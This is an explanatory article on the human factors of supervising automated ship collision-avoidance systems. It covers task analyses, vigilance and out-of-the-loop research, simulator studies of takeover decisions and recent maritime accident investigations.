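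The method, goal-directed task analysis, starts from a person's goals. The analyst asks which decisions each goal requires, which tasks lead to those decisions, and what information the person needs to make them. In the crossing example, one goal is to pass the westbound ship at a safe distance. The person must decide whether own ship has to give way, using information that includes the other ship's bearing, heading and type. Van de Merwe also drew on bridge procedures and traffic situations. He and his colleagues compared conventional navigation with supervision in case studies, and checked the results in workshops with experts.

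Under manual control, the officer detects objects, assesses the risk, plans an action and carries it out. These steps match the four functions of an avoidance system. In an exploratory study, Sharma used the same method and interviewed seven experienced navigators to find out what officers need to know while they navigate. Such an analysis identifies the information an officer needs about the ship and its surroundings, but a supervisor also needs information about the system.

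Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that a person can't adequately supervise a collision and grounding avoidance system without insight into how it processes information. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) groups what the supervisor needs to know into four categories: what the system has perceived, how it has reasoned, what it has decided and what it plans to do. The table lists those needs beside the officer's decisions in the crossing example.

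| Step | What the officer decides when steering | What the supervisor also needs to know about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | What is out there, and is each object a ship, a buoy or clutter? | Which objects it has detected, how it has classified them, and whether its sensors are working |
| Analysis | Is there a risk of collision, and who gives way? | Which ships it considers relevant, which is the greatest risk, what type of encounter it has identified, where it can manoeuvre, and what it considered in setting a safe speed |
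| Planning | Turn or slow down, by how much, and when? | Whether it intends to give way or stand on, and its planned track and speed |
| Action | Is the ship responding, and is the CPA increasing? | What it is doing now and what it will do next |

The supervisor may go through these steps in the opposite order. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that supervisors probably want to know first whether the system can avoid the collision. They would start with its decision and look at the analysis and sensor data only if they needed to understand more. This saves time when the plan is sound, but a supervisor who looks no further than a sensible-looking plan never checks what the system detected.

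The analysis is good evidence about which questions a supervisor would have to answer, but weaker evidence about how supervisors behave, because 11 navigators is a small group and few people anywhere had supervised such a system when the work began. The list of information needs is also not ranked by priority. As van de Merwe and colleagues acknowledge, it identifies what information should be available but not how much of it to show or when, and showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor.

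### The same crossing, steering and supervising

Adding a small wooden boat to the crossing example makes the difference between the two jobs easier to see. As before, the westbound ship is four miles away on a bearing of 045 degrees and own ship must give way. The boat, which has no AIS and returns a weak radar echo, lies stopped two miles away on a bearing of 040 degrees.

The officer who is steering sees the westbound ship, checks that its bearing is steady, reads a CPA of zero and recognises a crossing in which own ship gives way. A 40-degree turn would be enough to avoid it. Before ordering the turn, the officer looks where own ship is about to go, sees the boat and turns 60 degrees instead. Own ship passes 2.00 miles from the westbound ship and about 0.68 miles from the boat, and the officer watches both until they are clear.

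The officer is now supervising. The system has tracked the westbound ship and displays a plan to turn 40 degrees to starboard, with a CPA of 1.37 miles. The plan deals correctly with the westbound ship, but it would take own ship straight over the boat 10 minutes after the turn.

A supervisor has no reason to object to the planned track unless they have seen the boat it runs through. They must then work out why the system planned that track. The system may not have detected the boat, may have detected it and filtered it out as clutter, or may have it on its list of objects and have a second turn planned for later. The supervisor must intervene in the first two cases, but may be able to wait in the third. The view from the window and the first part of the track are the same in all three, so the supervisor needs to know what is on the system's list to tell them apart.

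Without the boat, the supervisor could infer from the plan alone, if it showed a clear turn to starboard, that the system had detected the westbound ship, had classified own ship as the give-way vessel and was acting on that. This inference becomes unreliable when there are several ships, because more than one line of reasoning could lead to the same turn.

It is also unreliable when the system does nothing. Suppose the westbound ship has an avoidance system too. As the stand-on vessel, the ship should at first hold course and speed, and its system does so. Its supervisor can't tell whether the system has correctly decided to stand on or has failed to detect own ship, because the planned track is a straight line in both cases. The difference matters a few minutes later if own ship fails to give way, since only a system that is tracking own ship will respond.

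The supervisor has to keep track of both the actual traffic and the system's version of it, because errors show up as differences between the two. If the system misses a boat, the supervisor can detect the error only by knowing both that the boat is there and that the system's display doesn't show it.

### What passes over, what stays and what is new

The next table compares the officer's tasks with the supervisor's.

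| Task | Officer steering | Supervisor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking ships, finding CPA and TCPA | Uses the radar and checks by eye | Checks the system's figures | Passes to the system |
| Deciding who gives way | Applies the COLREGs | Compares own answer with the system's | Passes to the system, but the supervisor must still be able to do it |
| Choosing course and speed | Chooses | Chooses only when intervening | Passes to the system |
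| Giving helm and engine orders | Gives them | Gives them only when intervening | Passes to the system |
| Preparing the route and depth limits | Prepares and checks them | Does the same for the system | Stays |
| Looking and listening | Does so from the bridge | Does so from the bridge, or ashore through cameras and microphones | Stays |
| Talking to other ships | Explains own intentions | Explains the system's intentions | Stays, and becomes harder |
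| Confirming that ships are past and clear | Watches bearing and range | Does the same, and checks that the system is still tracking them | Stays |
| Checking that the system has seen every hazard | None | Compares its list with the sea and chart | New |
| Judging its plan | None | Decides whether the plan is safe | New |
| Knowing its limits | None | Recognises conditions that it can't handle | New |
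| Deciding on takeover | None | Decides whether and when to intervene | New |
| Taking over and handing back | None | Moves from monitoring to steering and back | New |

To check that the system has detected every hazard, the supervisor needs a separate source of information. On the bridge, the supervisor can look out of the window, but such a source is harder to find ashore. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, observes that shore operators lack the physical cues they would have had on board and so depend more on the technology. If an operator's only information comes from the avoidance system, the operator cannot notice an object that the system missed.

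Judging a plan is a narrower task than making one. The supervisor only has to decide whether the system's manoeuvre is safe, complies with the rules and will be clear to other ships, not whether it is the best one. An officer who would have turned 60 degrees may have to accept a turn of 40. Many officers will find that uncomfortable, because a plan can be worse than their own without giving them a good reason to intervene.

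Knowing the system's limits includes knowing the numbers its programmers chose. For example, a system with a 5-degree limit for head-on meetings may hold its course where an officer in doubt would turn. The system is working as programmed, but a supervisor who doesn't know about the limit can't distinguish this from a malfunction.

The supervisor also has to recognise when the ship has left its operational envelope. Van de Merwe lists this as an open problem and asks whether the supervisor should detect it or the system should report it. He also asks at what point supervision becomes impossible. The system can't always report it, because some failures go undetected by the system itself. In discussing takeover, Cheng and colleagues distinguish situations where the system detects that it can't cope and raises an alarm asking the person to take control from those where the person has to discover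 the failure by watching. The person may fail to take over in either case, but an alarm that is easier to understand would help only in the first.

People still have to talk to other ships when the system steers, because most systems can't evaluate radio calls, but the task changes. If the westbound officer calls to ask whether own ship will pass astern, an officer who is steering can answer at once, because they know what they intend to do. A supervisor has to read the system's plan before answering, and then make sure that the system follows it. The frequent course changes in Løvoll and colleagues' simulation suggest that a system that keeps recalculating may change its plan after the supervisor has described it to another ship. Unless the supervisor can lock the agreed manoeuvre or take over, they can't guarantee that own ship will do what they said.

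### How a shore operator can fail

In *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships*, Abilio Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2019) studied how operators in a control centre ashore could fail at the same job. They used hierarchical task analysis to split the goal of avoiding a collision into tasks, and those into smaller tasks. They then sorted the tasks with a model of human thinking and examined how an operator could fail at each one.

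Cheng and colleagues count 22 human errors in that analysis. Many concern information. The operator may not check it, may misread or misunderstand it, or may fail to recognise an object, identify the source of an alert, or request information the system isn't showing. The others concern commands, which the operator may give late, give wrongly, omit, or send to the wrong ship.

An officer on a bridge can make most of these errors too, but only an operator responsible for several ships can give a helm order to the wrong one. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships, envisaged six ships per operator. In the crossing example, such an operator hears an alert and has to find out which of the six ships it concerns, then build up a picture of an encounter that an officer on the bridge would have been following for some time.

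The count of 22 errors is a poor measure of how dangerous the job is. Cheng and colleagues listed 190 errors in an earlier analysis of remotely operated ships, mainly because they divided the work more finely, and they cite a study of conventional ships that found 32. The lists are useful for design, since a display, a procedure or a training course might prevent each error, but they contain no measured probabilities. Cheng and colleagues note that data from the operation of autonomous ships is extremely scarce and that analysts have relied mainly on expert judgement.

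*Human-system concurrent task analysis* extends the method to the system's own tasks. It starts with a diagram of how an encounter could unfold, with branches for what the system and the operator might do at each point. It then breaks down the tasks of both side by side, which shows where one depends on the other. For example, the operator can't judge a plan that the system hasn't displayed. An analyst who listed only the operator's tasks might record the failure to judge it as a human error.

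Abilio Ramos and colleagues describe people as potentially "an ultimate safety barrier" against collision. In a related analysis, Ramos, Utne and colleagues add that autonomous ships don't fully remove the possibility of human error, because they still rely on operators for supervision, remote control and unexpected situations. Both points are right, and how much a supervisor reduces the risk depends on whether their failures are independent of the system's. Suppose, for illustration, that a system misses one hazard in 100 and that a supervisor with a separate view of the sea misses one in 10 of those. Together they miss one in 1,000. If the supervisor sees only what the system has detected, together they still miss one in 100.

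### Whether supervision is less work

Van de Merwe and colleagues say cost and efficiency are among the main reasons for automating ships, so it matters whether a supervisor has less to do than an officer. In one sense the supervisor clearly does, because the system does the plotting and the supervisor gives few orders. On an empty sea, the supervisor may have almost nothing to do.

The system removes much less of the supervisor's work during an encounter. In the table above, four tasks pass to the system and five new ones appear, and the supervisor still has to be able to decide who gives way in order to judge the plan. The best argument that the system saves work is that checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. This is convincing for two ships in open water, where the supervisor only has to read the plan, look at the predicted CPA and glance along the new course. With six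 ships and a shoal, the supervisor has to check the plan against each ship and the shoal and also work out why the system rejected the obvious alternative, so it might be quicker to solve the problem from scratch.

Supervisors can always make their job easier by checking less, but a supervisor who accepts each plan after a glance provides little supervision. Some of the apparent saving in work may therefore come from reduced checking.

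The timing of the work also matters. In *Cognitive Demands of Collision Avoidance in Simulated Ship Control*, Sauer reports an experiment in which people steered set courses on a radar simulator in 100 six-minute trials, with varying traffic and collision threat. The threat of collision affected their perceived workload, their use of two decision aids and their performance on a second task. Demand rose markedly as emergency trials went on. These people were steering, so the experiment doesn't measure a supervisor's workload, but it suggests that the heaviest work in manual navigation falls in the minutes when a supervisor would have to judge a plan and perhaps take over. Automation saves the most work in the quiet hours, when there was least to do. According to Cheng and colleagues, Abilio Ramos's analysis includes both boredom and information overload among the influences on human error.

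A company can turn the quiet hours into a saving by giving one person several ships. Suppose that each ship needs its supervisor's full attention for 10 minutes in every two hours, at random times. A supervisor with one ship is busy for five minutes an hour. With six ships it is 30 minutes an hour, which sounds manageable. But if *p* is the fraction of time for which each ship needs attention, here 1/12, the chance that at least two of the six need it at the same moment is

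$$1-(1-p)^6-6p(1-p)^5 \approx 0.083$$

For about five minutes in every hour, at least one ship that needed attention would have to wait. The real figure would probably be higher, because ships on the same route tend to meet heavy traffic or fog at the same time. In the crossing example, a 10-minute wait would leave the supervisor about four minutes before the collision if the system had failed to act. EMSA lists sufficient supervision capacity as a risk control separate from the reliability of the navigation systems and of the operators' responses when those systems fail.

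## Why it is hard to keep watch over a system that rarely fails

The task analyses list what a supervisor has to know and do, but they don't show that a person can keep doing it for hours when the system's plan is almost always sound. Psychologists have studied this kind of job since the 1940s, in radar rooms, cockpits and process plants, and give three main reasons people do it badly. Attention declines when little happens, people lose track of the situation when they take no action, and they check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one.

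### Attention, awareness and checking

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines missed more echoes the longer they sat at the screen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a plain dial whose pointer moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. People watched it for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. Their detection rate fell over the session, mostly within the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

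Mackworth's volunteers knew what to look for, whereas the supervisor of an avoidance system may have to notice an unexpected problem, such as a boat missing from a list, a wrongly classified trawler or a turn that comes too late. People can look straight at something unexpected without noticing it. In one simulation, 32 people supervised an autonomous ferry, and half of them failed to notice a gorilla among the passengers. Eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 16 had looked directly at it. Participants did no better after five minutes of monitoring than after 30, so this weakness is separate from the vigilance decrement.

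Loss of awareness has a different cause, which is that the supervisor doesn't work out the manoeuvre. An officer who orders a 40-degree turn expects the other ship's bearing to change and the CPA to rise to 1.37 miles, and has a reason to look again if that doesn't happen. A supervisor who reads about the same turn on a display has no such expectation unless they deliberately form one. Researchers describe such a supervisor as "out of the loop".

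In 1995, Mica Endsley, who developed the three-level account of situation awareness, and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects people's ability to take over from it. People made decisions with varying amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide without it and understood the situation less well, although they had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others. Similarly, a supervisor on a ship's bridge might be able to point to all six ships nearby but not realise that two of them are about to meet, and that one will have to turn towards own ship.

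People check reliable systems less because they rarely find a fault and are often wrong when they object. Suppose that the system's plan is unsafe in one encounter in 1,000, and that the ship has ten encounters a day. The supervisor will see an unsafe plan about once every 100 days. If they recognise 90 per cent of unsafe plans and wrongly object to 1 per cent of safe ones, then over 1,000 encounters they will make on average 0.9 correct objections and about ten mistaken ones. Only about one objection in 12 will be right, so even a supervisor who did not trust the system too much would learn to hesitate before objecting.

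### Bainbridge's argument

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge brought these problems together in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a short paper that draws mainly on process plants and aircraft. Her main argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest.
2. The operator's remaining job is to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.
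3. Even a well-motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour without losing effectiveness.
4. Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the process, and people acquire and maintain both by controlling it.
5. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, so the task is then harder than usual.

She concluded that automation can leave people with the work they do worst, in the least favourable conditions and with less preparation than before. The most successful automatic systems, which need intervention least often, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

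Bainbridge also found it ironic that owners install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it does the job properly. If the machine processes more information than a person can, or does so faster, the operator can't check each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A ship's supervisor is most likely to face this problem in heavy traffic near a shoal.

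Alarms and logging requirements only partly solve this problem. An alarm can detect abnormal values, but somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. A plant manager can require operators to log readings at regular intervals, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A ship's bridge watch alarm has a similar limitation. It sounds if the officer doesn't reset it every few minutes, and if nobody responds, it alerts others on board. Resetting it shows that somebody is awake and within reach of the button, but not that they have looked at the traffic.

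An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For instance, an autopilot that needs more and more rudder to hold course will keep the ship on track until the rudder reaches its limit. A helmsman would probably have felt the change earlier.

### Endsley's oversight model

In Endsley's 2017 model of human oversight of autonomy, situation awareness links the system's design to the person's performance. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, summarise the model as claiming that how well people oversee a system and intervene depends on their awareness and workload, and that they may pay less attention to the automation as it becomes more reliable and robust. A reliable system rarely fails under the conditions it was built for, and a robust one copes with a wide range of conditions.

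In this model, attention depends partly on trust in the system and partly on competing tasks. The display affects how easily the person can find and understand information. The division of work affects how engaged they are, since a person who still makes some decisions has to process information that a passive monitor can ignore. Designers can therefore influence how well the person keeps watch by changing the display, leaving particular decisions to the person, or varying how much the system does as conditions change.

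Endsley used the term "automation conundrum" for the problem that better automation leaves the person less able to take over. Even so, better automation can make the ship safer. Let $s$ be the fraction of encounters in which the system would fail to keep the ship safe, and $m$ the fraction of those failures that the supervisor doesn't correct. Leaving aside mistaken interventions, the ship comes to harm in a fraction $s \times m$ of encounters, or one in 1,000 with the earlier illustrative figures of one in 100 and one in ten. Suppose new software reduces $s$ to one in 1,000, but the supervisor's attention declines so much that $m$ rises to one in two. The supervisor then leaves five times as large a share of failures uncorrected, but the ship comes to harm in only one in 2,000 encounters.

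The model identifies what influences $m$ but doesn't give values, so a designer can't use it to calculate how much a particular supervisor will miss. The conundrum does mean that a designer can't measure how well people correct an unreliable prototype and assume they will correct the reliable product equally well, which is a common shortcut in safety cases.

Saghafian and colleagues reviewed 12 articles from several industries and found that they often treat oversight and transparency as nearly the same thing, although an overseer also needs the power to intervene. The distinction matters on a ship because even a perfect display of the system's plan doesn't help a supervisor who isn't watching it.

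### When encounters take minutes

Much of the research on automation concerns aircraft and cars, where a person may have only seconds to react. The ships in the crossing example had 14.1 minutes, and the extra time weakens some of Bainbridge's premises more than others.

The system still leaves the human supervisor some tasks at sea, such as answering radio calls and spotting a wooden boat that it has missed. The supervisor is also likely to have to take over at awkward times, such as in fog, in heavy traffic or near a shoal, although a sensor can also fail on a clear day in an empty sea.

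The premise about attention needs more care. Mackworth's double jump was gone in a moment, whereas a ship on a steady bearing remains visible for many minutes. Suppose a supervisor has only an even chance of noticing it at each look but looks every two minutes. After five looks, the chance of having missed it every time is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 0.03$$

and about four of the 14 minutes still remain. An officer whose attention comes and goes may therefore be perfectly adequate at sea and hopeless in a car.

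The calculation treats the five looks as independent, but a supervisor who is asleep, absorbed in a phone or out of the room misses all of them. Repeated looks also don't help if the supervisor has already decided that an echo is clutter. Slow encounters protect against brief lapses but not long ones, which an uneventful watch makes more likely.

Time also helps a supervisor rebuild a picture of the traffic, but perhaps less than it seems to. Bainbridge noted that process operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The crossing encounter lasts at most 15 minutes. The supervisor has even less time than that, because for the first several minutes a system that has failed to detect the other ship behaves exactly like one that will turn later.

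Some emergencies at sea develop in seconds. A ship at 12 knots covers a quarter of a mile in 75 seconds, so if a small boat with no usable radar echo comes into view at that range in fog, the supervisor has little time to act. In a channel, a wrong turn towards shallows a tenth of a mile away puts the same ship aground in 30 seconds. The supervisor may reach that channel at the end of a watch, after three hours of looking at an empty sea.

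### Gamers and navigators at NTNU

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues tested several of these ideas at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, as reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024). They asked 32 people to supervise simulated autonomous ferries and intervene when a collision threatened. Cheng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, described the set-up and analysed the collision data.

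The simulator reproduced *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that NTNU designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The simulated ferry crossed back and forth at 3 knots among 7-metre boats moving at about 5 knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. In the test, stopping put the ferry in the path of another boat, which would hit it unless the operator took over. The system had responded to the nearer boat as designed, so an operator who checked only that response would have found nothing wrong.

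The researchers varied five factors:

| Factor | Levels | Result in Veitch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 16 licensed navigators or 16 gamers | Both had useful skills, and neither group did better than the other |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Ferries to supervise | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
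| Decision support system | Available or unavailable | Worse without it |

Each operator completed two interventions. In one, the automation detected the critical event and handed over control. In the other, the operator had to detect the event unprompted and take control.

Cheng and colleagues measured how long each operator took to switch to manual control, and how far the ferry was from both boats at that moment and afterwards. They used 15.4 metres, the combined length of the ferry and one boat, as the minimum safe distance. They also asked the operators in interviews whether they had noticed the danger in advance and had a plan for avoiding it.

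In ten sessions, the ferry collided before the operator had taken over, and in three more it collided afterwards. The time available had the largest effect on takeover performance, followed by task complexity (which included the number of ferries) and whether there was a warning. With three ferries, the researchers' statistical model gives a 31 per cent probability that the operator fails to take over in time and a 15 per cent probability of failure in the manoeuvring that follows. If the analysis included all 64 interventions and half of them involved three ferries, 31 per cent corresponds to ten sessions out of 32, which would mean that all ten early collisions happened to people supervising three ferries.

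The effect is large, but the number of ferries may not be the whole cause. The three-ferry sessions also had more traffic, with 15 boats in the canal instead of fewer than ten. An operator with one ferry could stay in the main view, while an operator with three had to switch between ferries and work out which one was in trouble.

Cheng and colleagues likewise found that monitoring time mattered only in combination with the time available. The small effect of monitoring time may not hold over a full watch at sea, which commonly lasts four hours, because 30 minutes is roughly where Bainbridge's limit begins. The researchers also required participants to keep monitoring the screens, which largely excluded the possibility that a bored operator would stop looking. In a longer simulation of unmanned vehicles, operators had little to do, and their attention to the task declined over the hours. The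 best performers coped through extreme focus or by switching attention in ways that kept them engaged.

The comparison of gamers and navigators is also less settled than the table suggests. In an earlier version of the paper with nearly the same title (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), gamers had an advantage in some combinations of conditions. With 16 people in each group, the results for each combination come from very few sessions. Saghafian and colleagues, however, cite research on ship monitoring in which experienced operators were better at handling emergencies and at delaying unnecessary interventions. Both results could be right, because the ferry test required a quick response to a threat that was certainly real, while a navigator's experience may be more useful for recognizing when an odd-looking plan is safe to leave alone.

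### One operator, several ships

The results with three ferries are directly relevant to plans, such as MUNIN's, for one operator to supervise six ships. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes such an arrangement for open-sea areas with little traffic, in which the operator would spend about ten minutes of each hour inspecting each vessel.

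On that schedule, each ship goes unwatched for 50 minutes at a time. If the 14.1-minute crossing encounter begins at a random time, the chance that it starts and finishes while the operator is inspecting other ships is

$$\frac{50-14.1}{60}\approx 0.60$$

So in six cases out of ten, the operator would not look at the ship before the collision unless an alarm prompted them to. Hourly inspection may be enough to catch an overheating engine, but it is nearly useless for preventing a collision that the system has not predicted.

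Shortening each visit to 100 seconds would let the operator check all six ships in ten minutes and leave none unwatched for more than 8.3 minutes. The operator would then see every such encounter with at least 5.8 minutes to spare. But they would also have to understand a new traffic situation every 100 seconds, 36 times an hour, and would find nothing wrong on almost every visit. A person doing that for four hours would probably look at the screens without taking in much.

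Alarms let the operator respond to alerts instead of checking each ship regularly, but the operator then depends on the system to detect when it is in difficulty. *Review of Explainable Decision Support* reports that operators struggle to monitor even one uncrewed vessel effectively with current interfaces, and warns that several could overload them. *Command and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, a paper on shore control centres, describes a worse case, in which a complex system suddenly fails and an operator who can't see how it works has too little time to diagnose the problem and recover. Christensen and colleagues propose that the ship make a cautious manoeuvre while it waits for the operator to respond to an alert, to gain time. This would ease the pressure when several ships need help at once, but it also depends on the system detecting the problem.

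The evidence is against having one person supervise six ships in coastal traffic. There is less evidence about the open ocean, because nobody in the NTNU experiment supervised ships that meet only a few others a day. An operator supervising such ships might have ample time for every alarm, but would also have longer quiet periods than any participant experienced.

### Collisions with an officer on watch

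On a conventional ship on passage, an autopilot usually steers while the officer monitors it and looks out for traffic. Accidents on such ships therefore offer some evidence about passive watchkeeping, even though no avoidance system was choosing the manoeuvres.

In the annual report that the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch published in July 2025 (MAIB, 2025), the chief inspector wrote that "humans do not make good monitors", because people with too little to do will find something else to occupy them. He said that significant collisions and groundings of merchant vessels show no sign of reducing, and called for a radical rethink of the watchkeeper's role (statement reproduced in IIMS, *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published*). According to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025), the report also describes watchkeepers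 as often reluctant to use alert functions that could warn them of a problem, and MAIB intends to examine this more closely in future investigations.

MAIB had completed a full investigation of only one of the four collisions in the statement. That was the December 2021 collision in the Baltic, in which the cargo ship *Scot Carrier* struck the barge *Karin Høj*, killing both people aboard the barge. MAIB attributed it to poor watchkeeping. The *Scot Carrier*'s officer had been using a tablet computer and made a planned course change without properly checking for traffic. This fits the chief inspector's description of someone who has too little to do while monitoring a system, but automation contributed at most indirectly, by leaving the officer free to do something else.

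The other three cases support the chief inspector's argument less firmly. MAIB completed a preliminary assessment of the collision between *Scot Explorer* and *Happy Falcon*. In his statement, he mentions the collision as a sign that watchkeeping needs to change, but does not attribute it to automation. The collision between *Verity* and *Polesie* in the German Bight in 2023 killed five of the *Verity*'s crew. MAIB was still investigating it in July 2025, so he cited it before anyone had published a finding on its cause.

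In March 2025, the container ship *Solong* hit the tanker *Stena Immaculate*, which was anchored off the English coast. One of the *Solong*'s crew is missing, presumed dead. The BBC's *'Radical rethink needed' over ship lookouts after North Sea crash* reports that, according to MAIB's interim report, neither ship had a dedicated lookout and visibility was patchy. Prosecutors charged the *Solong*'s master with gross negligence manslaughter, which he denied. An anchored tanker is a slow-developing hazard, so this case counts against the idea that having minutes to react is enough. The interim findings do not establish why the *Solong* failed to turn or whether its automation contributed.

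The grounding of the container ship *NCL Salten* near Trondheim in May 2025 is even weaker evidence. The officer of the watch told police that he had been alone and had fallen asleep. This is his own account rather than an inquiry's finding, and it points to fatigue as much as to the difficulty of monitoring. A tired officer can fall asleep even when he has plenty to do, although an automatic system that keeps the ship moving removes one thing that might have woken him.

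These cases show that qualified officers sometimes stop monitoring for long enough to miss an entire encounter, which the NTNU experiment was not set up to measure. They can't be used to estimate how often passive watchkeeping fails, because investigators examine the watches that end in an accident, not the far larger number in which a bored officer looks up in time.

### The case for a machine lookout

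Supporters of automation draw the opposite lesson from the same accidents. They point out that a person was already responsible for the lookout on each of these ships, which didn't prevent the accident, and that cameras and computers don't get bored. Freight News' *Call for AI solution to prevent vessel collisions* reports that MAIB's findings prompted calls for a law requiring ships to carry advanced situational awareness technology.

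This is a good argument against relying on a lone officer, but a less convincing one for a machine that only sounds an alarm. Radar and AIS can already warn an officer about a ship ahead, and MAIB complains that watchkeepers are reluctant to use such functions. They could easily switch off a new automatic lookout too if it produced many false alarms. If the machine also called the master or a second officer when nobody responded, it would no longer depend on the person whose attention had lapsed.

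An avoidance system that steers goes further, because it can turn the ship while the officer is asleep. Let $h$ be the fraction of encounters in which an officer who is steering would fail to keep the ship safe. Using the same symbols as before, supervision is safer than conventional navigation if

$$s \times m < h$$

If the system fails less often than the officer would have, the ship is safer than before even when the supervisor corrects nothing and $m$ is 1. Bainbridge's argument therefore shows that a company can't justify a mediocre system by pointing to the person watching it, but it doesn't prove that automatic avoidance is a mistake. Nobody yet has good figures for $s$ or $h$ on ships in ordinary service, and $s$ has to include dangerous manoeuvres that no officer would have made.

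Kalevi Tervo of ABB suggests dividing the work between the crew and the system by time. He told MarineLink that the quiet hours on the open sea suit an electronic lookout but tire and bore people, and that under certain conditions the bridge could be unattended during those hours while the crew rested. Nobody would have to watch an empty sea, and a rested officer should be more useful in the channel at the end of the passage. However, the arrangement depends heavily on the system recognising that the quiet period is ending and calling the officer early enough.

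*Safety by Design*, a 2026 book on automation and remote operations, argues against treating the removal of people as an improvement in itself. In Aarset (2026), *Book Review*, Stig Ole Johnsen argues that these ships become safer when designers understand the operators' actual work and build the technology around it. Tervo's proposal could meet that standard if its designers treated the call to the officer as part of the system. They would have to test it on people who had just woken, with real traffic on the display, and measure how long they took to understand it.

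## Deciding whether and when to take over

Suppose the system announces that it will turn 40 degrees to starboard in 90 seconds. A supervisor who is awake, at the controls and looking at the right ship must still decide whether to let it turn or take over, and either choice can be wrong.

### Two kinds of mistake

A supervisor can err by leaving a bad manoeuvre alone or, less obviously, by taking over when the system's manoeuvre is sound. Taking over unnecessarily can cause the accident the supervisor wanted to prevent, because it replaces a good plan with a hurried one. It also uses up attention that another ship may need.

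| | Supervisor takes over in time | Supervisor doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover needed | Correct takeover (TP) | Missed takeover (FN) |
| Takeover not needed | Needless takeover (FP) | Correct restraint (TN) |

The letters are the usual abbreviations for true and false positives and negatives. A needed takeover that comes too late counts as missed. Three scores follow from the number of cases in each cell:

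$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

Sensitivity is the share of needed takeovers that the supervisor makes, and specificity is the share of sound manoeuvres that the supervisor leaves alone. Both measures are needed, since a supervisor who takes over at every alert has a sensitivity of 100 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can also mislead. If the system is right 99 times in 100, a supervisor who never takes over has an accuracy of 99 per cent but misses every needed takeover.

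### Seven officers in a fjord

Researchers in Norway measured these scores in a full-size bridge simulator. Seven junior deck officers each went through the same eight scenarios in random order, for a total of 56 runs. The researchers based the scenarios on difficult situations from a record of 1,010 ferry crossings in Storfjorden. Own ship was an 80-metre container ship in a part of the fjord three to four miles wide.

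The officer came onto the bridge only when the system raised an alert. An electronic chart showed the original route and the system's proposed deviation, but not the reasons for it. The autopilot would start the manoeuvre one to two minutes later unless the officer took over. In some scenarios, the system proposed holding course and speed. Three experts independently judged whether each scenario called for a takeover, and their judgments served as the correct answers.

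Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, describe what appears to be the same experiment. They report that the participants were final-year students with at least two years at sea, and that the researchers told them they were in a remote operations centre in charge of eight ships, too many to follow in detail. The experiment therefore tested how well people judge a plan without having followed the situation beforehand, but not whether they would stay alert through a long watch.

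A takeover was needed in half of the 56 runs. The officers missed as many needed takeovers as they made needless ones, so their overall sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were equal. They made at least seven needless takeovers in the 28 runs that called for none (five in one scenario, and at least two more by a single officer in others), so all three measures were at most 75 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

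The overall score averages over large differences between scenarios and between officers. In scenario 8, all seven officers correctly took over, but in scenario 5 only two made the right decision. One officer took over in seven of the eight scenarios, catching all four bad plans but also overriding three of the four good ones. Another took over only twice and so missed at least two of the four bad plans.

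In Scenario 5, a ferry that should have held its course under the COLREGs instead gave way to a larger cruise ship, as happens in real traffic. Five officers took over although the experts thought the system's plan was fine. Two of those takeovers led to a close-quarters situation, in which ships pass dangerously near each other. In interviews afterwards, the officers were unaware of this and believed they had understood the traffic and acted adequately. A supervisor who doesn't notice such a mistake learns nothing from it and would probably report the takeover as a success.

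The officers did well in simple encounters, where the reason for turning to starboard for one crossing ship is obvious. They did worse when several ships were involved. In one scenario that Madsen and colleagues describe, two ships approached from starboard. The system planned to pass behind the nearer one and then turn to port to move farther from the other. Officers thought it planned to turn to port across the bows of both. The experienced navigator who drew up the plan had deliberately made it sub-optimal, so an officer who rejected it would have been right to do so, but would have been objecting to a manoeuvre the ship was not going to make.

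Officers who said they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than those who said they didn't, and the two groups did not clearly differ in how often they took over. Madsen and colleagues report that the officers' ratings of how easily they could follow the system ranged from 21 to 78 on a scale of 0 to 100. Seven people are too few to rule out a moderate link. Still, a company learns very little about its supervisors' decisions by asking them whether they understand the system.

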